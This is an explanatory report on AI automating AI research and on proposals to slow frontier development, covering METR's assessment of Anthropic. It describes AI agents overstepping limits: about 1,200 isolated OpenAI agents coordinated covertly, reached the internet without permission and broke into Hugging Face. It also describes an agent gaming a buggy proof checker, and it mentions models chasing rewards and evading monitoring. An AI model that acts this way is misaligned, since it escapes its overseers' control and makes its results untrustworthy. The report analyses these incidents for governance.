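AI models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies increasingly train models instead on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models generate their own data. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new model is better. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

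Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a dispute over how far this method can go. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a much more efficient way of learning, since human learning shows that one is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what self-driving cars have needed. An AI that had learned many digital skills efficiently might need only a little real-world data to learn the rest.

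Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the data does not exist. Research depends on skills that people never write down, such as running a huge computing cluster or sensing which project will work. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described the job aloud, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says the work already depends on a few experts.

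GPT-6 Astra gives Davidson some support, because it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. But players quickly find out whether a move in a game worked, while people using the skills on Reed's list often don't get such quick feedback. The disagreement is also mostly about timing. Davidson thinks AI might transform the world within months of automating its own research, while sceptics expect the necessary breakthroughs to take perhaps five or twenty years. A five-year delay would give institutions much longer to prepare, though it would still be very short compared with earlier technologies.

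Some research tasks may resist automation for other reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that is cheaper to run from AI that can do more kinds of work. If people still have to do some essential tasks, running more copies of the same AI only adds to the work waiting for those people. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will remain.

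Long training runs are a simpler obstacle, because nobody can use the next model until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, a company could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable model. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

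Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much the length of this cycle matters. The model compares how strongly a gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The resulting number works like the reproduction number of a disease, so small gains grow from one cycle to the next when it is above 1. If the number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, a small gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers a company has. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

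Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would do so alone, because each one's advances help the others. The acceleration can be strong but still end when the remaining ideas become too hard. Long training runs on their own are therefore more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent it, but nobody knows how short a useful run can become.

### What researchers at Google DeepMind think

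Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examined most of these obstacles from inside one of the leading AI companies in *From AGI to ASI*. By artificial superintelligence (ASI), they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They say there is no earlier case from which to forecast self-improvement, so it could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between.

They worry less than many economists about ideas getting harder to find. The 18-fold growth in researchers that kept Moore's law going took more than forty years. A company with automated researchers could multiply their number by 18 within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year, so after about two years the company could run 18 times as many researchers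 at no extra cost. But this comparison covers only the researchers' thinking. As Genewein and colleagues say, automated researchers would still have to run experiments, which may keep getting larger.

They take more seriously the problem of telling whether a new system is really better, which the models of r leave out. Once AI surpasses people, people can't easily grade its work, and automatic tests have flaws that AI can exploit. In a study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents noticed, warned the rest and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it. If a company automated its research in this way, its models' test scores could rise sharply without the models getting any better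 at research.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. For example, a model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not have discovered general relativity. If this barrier exists, a single AI might not rise far above human level, and new ideas would have to wait for experiments in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues think very large groups of such AIs could still achieve much more than people can. That would be enough to end the human pace, even if no single AI were far above human level.

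### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that faster progress in AI would also mean faster progress in fields like medicine, energy and materials, and that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even if AI never improves itself, compute stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly, provided that AI can meaningfully replace human researchers.

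They compare human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, with the total amount of thinking that AI can do, which has been growing about 25-fold a year. AI contributes little to research at first, but soon after matching the human contribution, it far exceeds it. They say that even if improvements slowed to half their rate, AI's contribution could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

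Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. If effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year for the next century, the total over that century is about 1,340 times what the world does in a year now. Doing that much in ten years would take, on average, about 134 times today's effort. If researchers duplicate so much work that λ is only a half, it would take about a thousand times today's effort. A millionfold increase far exceeds both figures.

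Critics object that the comparison of growth rates unfairly counts every improvement in chips and algorithms as extra AI researchers, but counts human researchers by number alone, although they also get better tools each year. The sources of AI's growth also depend on each other, since investors would probably spend less on chips if algorithms stopped improving. And many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did after its cost fell rapidly. These are good reasons not to extend a 25-fold growth rate for ten years. But the argument depends on only a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase, so growth could slow a great deal and still be fast enough.

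The need for experiments is a much bigger problem for this argument, because all the extra effort is thinking, and most sciences also need physical work. If thinking and physical work matter equally, as in the laboratory example above, even unlimited thinking makes progress ten times as fast only if σ is above about 0.77. Davidson has good reasons to believe σ is higher than this in AI research, where a small test on a computer can often replace a large one. Those reasons are weaker for medicine or materials, where researchers have to wait for patients and chemical reactions. A century of progress in a decade is therefore more plausible in software and mathematics than in technology as a whole.

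Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. According to Transformer, people on both sides of the data dispute mostly agree that such delays would remain. An AI might still have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

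## The proposal to keep the pace human by choice

Vinge thought restraint was futile because whoever held back would lose to somebody else. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the kind of company Vinge had in mind, and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. Others would go further and not build general, autonomous AI at all. These proposals all assume self-improving AI is possible, but they would restrict quite different things.

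### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident at OpenAI. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the company had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group behaving as badly could take over computers across the internet.

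Amodei wants companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he expects progress to "still seem fast". In his view, the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for this purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or stop internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A company would have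 to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and it could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period limits the pace most directly. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8% and a 90-day wait by at most half. The wait would matter far more in an intelligence explosion, because the rest of the cycle would shrink while the wait stayed the same length. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its automated researchers worked. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which is too many to keep the pace human.

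A company could get around the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". Regulators would therefore have to add up all the improvement since the last wait, which would require a way to measure it.

### Why training compute is a poor gauge

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which models count as frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. But according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

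If software keeps cutting the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would then exempt increasingly capable models. Lawmakers could lower it, and Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 since June, but at this rate a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Further cuts would cover more and more small developers. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run.

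This is also a problem for treaties. Many plans for international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than an algorithm. In a forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models, or may already be. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers "most" Claude models, so the largest may have exceeded it.

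Regulators can still use compute, but a company's total stock of chips and the share used to make models more capable would be a better gauge than the operations in a single training run. Companies need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how companies divide their compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI's actions.

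### Measuring the models instead

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting what a model learns in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed to measure this by how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 48%.

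Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

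They may not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year through 2025 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the newer rate continues, OpenAI will enter Pachocki's window in about two and a half months and leave it after four. At the older rate, OpenAI would have taken almost a year and a half to enter it.

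Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for research but has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The table's figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
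|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

Companies could also make their loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but would probably miss some subtler ones. Kaplan adds that a worse loss does a company no harm, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas to get a worse capability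 score the company would have to make its product worse or lie.

His last worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models learn by trial and error, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because the largest was also the most aware that it might be in a test. Pretraining also has its own dangers, since models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models monitoring them will improve too.

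Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the general capability of finished models, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. Together, these measures are a better target for a speed limit than loss alone, but no single number combines them, so somebody would have to judge when a company had gone too far.

The choice of measure also affects who has to slow down first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict, so a shared limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. This gives Anthropic, Kaplan's employer, a reason to dislike such a limit, though his comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 holds either way. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could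 fairly easily build a shared test, and measuring loss per character would remove the effect of splitting text differently.

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's cap as a first step but see a bigger problem in companies continuing to find better algorithms without using them. At a sixfold gain a year, a one-year cap would leave a company with methods six times as efficient as those in its models. The company could catch up very quickly once the cap ended, or a rival could steal the methods. The delay might still be worthwhile, since the years before the catch-up could matter more than the faster progress during it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on algorithms as well, which would require someone to know what the researchers are working on.

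### Seeing inside the companies

Outsiders know little about companies' best models, because companies use them internally first. 机器之心 reported that by November, Anthropic had three unreleased models, and that the latest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model. A law that applied only to released products would not have covered the model most useful for building the next one.

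Chan and colleagues therefore make visibility the first of their three priorities for governments. They say current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would improve the estimates of r, which now depend on guesses about company budgets. Companies would also report who decides to give AI more responsibility in research, how people oversee it, and any incidents.

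None of this would slow anything down by itself. The second priority is to develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and the third is to prepare society for its effects. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

Embedded evaluators are the most direct way to check what companies report, but the first attempt shows how hard it is to make their findings public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a plan to slow AI down shouldn't spread methods for accelerating it, but it leaves readers to trust METR's conclusions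 without seeing the evidence behind them. Government inspectors could see that evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do.

### Building tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger of AI comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but it is narrow and acts only when asked. Aguirre would allow such tools but would not build systems that are strong in all three respects. He proposes capping computation at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 per second for running it. He also proposes strict liability for the riskiest systems, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not negligent.

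The training cap now looks far too high. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth of it, and Anthropic's models already do a good part of the company's research. The proposal would have to rely mainly on liability and limits on autonomy to keep progress at a human pace.

Yoshua Bengio's alternative restricts the AI's role rather than its power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also check the actions that AI agents propose, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking it if that chance was too high.

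The usual objection is that people will turn tools into agents. Someone could ask a question-answering system what a skilled agent would do next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will do this because agents are more useful. That makes a tool-only policy hard to enforce, but a law could still forbid the loop or hold its builder liable. Even a successful policy might not keep the pace human. Bengio wants his system to speed up science. People would still decide what to do with its theories, but it might produce them faster than anyone could study them.

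### Rivals, courts and cures

Competition is the oldest objection to slowing down. Amodei estimates, according to Parekh, that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Because of this competition, Amodei wants the law to bind every frontier company, and he rejects a complete stop, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. So far the American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit the pace of development.

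The critic Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should set the terms. He notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, but their support won't reassure anyone who suspects that the leading companies want to protect their positions.

An agreement among competitors to slow down may also be illegal. Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back what they sell, and an antitrust suit in September 2026 brought the idea of a joint slowdown before the courts. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic has. Legislation would also avoid most of the legal difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have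 not made an agreement with each other.

Congress has not passed such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could move when the Democrats take over both chambers in January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have sponsored a bill to restrain AI development. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could resist any such bill, but a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

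Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His waiting period partly addresses this concern because it restricts using new models to improve AI, but not to study disease. Clinical trials would also take years anyway.

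Whether a delay is worth it depends on how large the danger is. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. People who think the risk is minuscule, as Hattiangadi and colleagues do, will think no delay could reduce it that much, but Amodei thinks a year or two of safety work could.

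## How far AI has already sped up AI research

Amodei called for a slowdown partly because he believed AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. His company, Anthropic, let staff from METR, an outside organization, work there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to look for evidence of this. In their assessment, published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

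### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

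METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same combined benchmark score that Kaplan used. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Calculating the index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. Different assumptions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the pace of progress has barely changed or nearly tripled.

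The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast by comparison.

A single jump can also look like acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models in the spring of 2026, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress might later fall back towards its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could support this reading, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding them raised the estimate from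 about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum commenter, redraws METR's chart with both a jump and a lasting acceleration. That version fits quite well, and in it progress apart from the jump is 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before.

Most of the METR team, though not all, concluded from everything they had seen, not just the index, that progress was about twice as fast, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain, and success on these can overstate how useful a model is. An earlier study in METR's *Notes* found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks, and so are METR's latest tests of public models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model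 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company began hiring faster or hiring better people.

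METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers the missing explanation. Once AI let researchers test more ideas, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

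(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Doubling both a company's labour and its compute doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Labour therefore supplies less than half of the gain, and by this reasoning Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, so it needs checking against the company's records of experiment compute. Even if the argument is right, AI may be partly responsible for the extra chips, because its ability to use them made them worth buying. Whether the acceleration comes from chips or from AI labour matters more for the future, since an acceleration that needs ever more chips can slow when growth in the chip supply does, while one that comes from AI labour alone might not.

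Outsiders can't settle how far AI has sped up AI research because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this for themselves. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

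Anthropic's public statements about how much AI has sped up its research were more cautious than its private ones, which counts against the suspicion that it was exaggerating to impress investors. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's public risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

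### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has made models improve twice as fast, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that the average Anthropic researcher now works about ten times as fast. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better algorithms must be responsible for the whole acceleration. Suppose compute used to contribute a share c of progress, and progress is now a times as fast. Algorithms must then be improving faster by a factor of:

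(a − c) / (1 − c)

If the rate of progress has doubled and compute used to contribute half of progress, algorithms are now improving three times as fast as before. If compute contributed a third, they are improving two and a half times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms also takes experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute has kept growing at its old rate, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. Faster discovery also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about ten times.

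The table starts from METR's range of estimates and applies the steps before that last adjustment, assuming that compute contributed half of past progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Progress in models | Progress in algorithms | Speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
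| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Modest differences in the first column become very large ones in the last, so "about ten" could easily be three or twenty. Tadepalli's objection applies here too, because the result depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute. If Anthropic had tripled that compute relative to its old trend, researchers would need to work only three times as fast, rather than about ten times, to triple progress in algorithms.

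If Cotra is right that experiment compute did not grow faster, the result is also evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments. Algorithms could improve three times as fast only if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments were above about 0.6. That would rule out Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, though compute could still become a serious limit later.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's employees estimate. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. When making such estimates, people tend to think of the tasks AI has sped up most, while Cotra's figure covers everything a researcher does, including meetings, reading and deciding what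 to try.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Anthropic's own figures

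Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

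Even so, eight times as much code may imply a substantial speed-up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the gain from coding agents is more than twofold under all the standard economic models. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and the rest of the work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. The argument assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

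In March, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the median answer were literally true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, thought in April that this was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is well below METR's estimate.

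Anthropic has also tested Claude on parts of the research itself. It gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without changing the result. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, the task has a clear goal and success can be measured with a clock, so it is the kind of task AI was already best at.

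A more open-ended test had agents work on a problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

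Choosing the next step is closer to the judgement that sceptics think AI lacks. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next, given the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The increase is better evidence of progress, since every model was tested on the same moments, though a Claude judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

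### Why self-reports are hard to trust

METR has good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, it let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random half of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The result is of little use for judging the tools of late 2026, and METR had difficulty repeating the trial. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers had refused to join a follow-up because they didn't want to work without AI. The follow-up therefore lacked the people who depended on AI most, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could no longer time tasks reliably when people ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably helping more than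 it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

METR has since had to ask people directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. Speed can rise more than value because people can use AI to finish a low-priority task much faster, or to take on one they would otherwise have skipped, while adding much less to what they achieve. The same participants' estimates of the value multiplier rise steadily, from 1.3 for March 2025 to an expected 2.5 by March 2027.

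Anthropic has also used surveys as evidence that its models could not yet replace researchers. METR (2026) reviewed one such case in May and objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the counting of a missing answer as a "no". The same weaknesses apply when a survey suggests a large speed-up. The polls at Anthropic are some evidence that AI helps a great deal, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a threefold speed-up from a tenfold one.

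### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

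This is a reason not to assume that every leading company has sped up as much as Anthropic. AI may still be contributing at Google DeepMind by supplying the extra research effort that steady progress requires as ideas get harder to find. AI's contribution at Anthropic is also hard to judge, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without it.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have meant any help from AI in building its successors, which would be consistent with steady progress. The company could also have sped up since October. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, so the October report deserves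 more weight until the company publishes newer figures.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic has been adding chips and staff throughout, so even a confirmed doubling would not establish a self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues broke down their condition for one, in which a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has to speed up further improvement by more than 1%:

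e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) > 1

The first term, e₁, is the percentage change in the rate of further improvements due to the state of the field. It is lower when ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe the loop through AI, in which more efficient algorithms make models more capable (e₂) and more capable models make research more productive (e₃). If e₁ were 0.4, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6.

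Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index, their measure of capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9%, based on what engineers have reported about AI's help since coding agents appeared. They add that there is ample evidence this figure has been rising lately. Both numbers are rough, because the 9% depends on the self-reports that METR distrusts and the 15% depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the same uncertainty that surrounds the returns to research.

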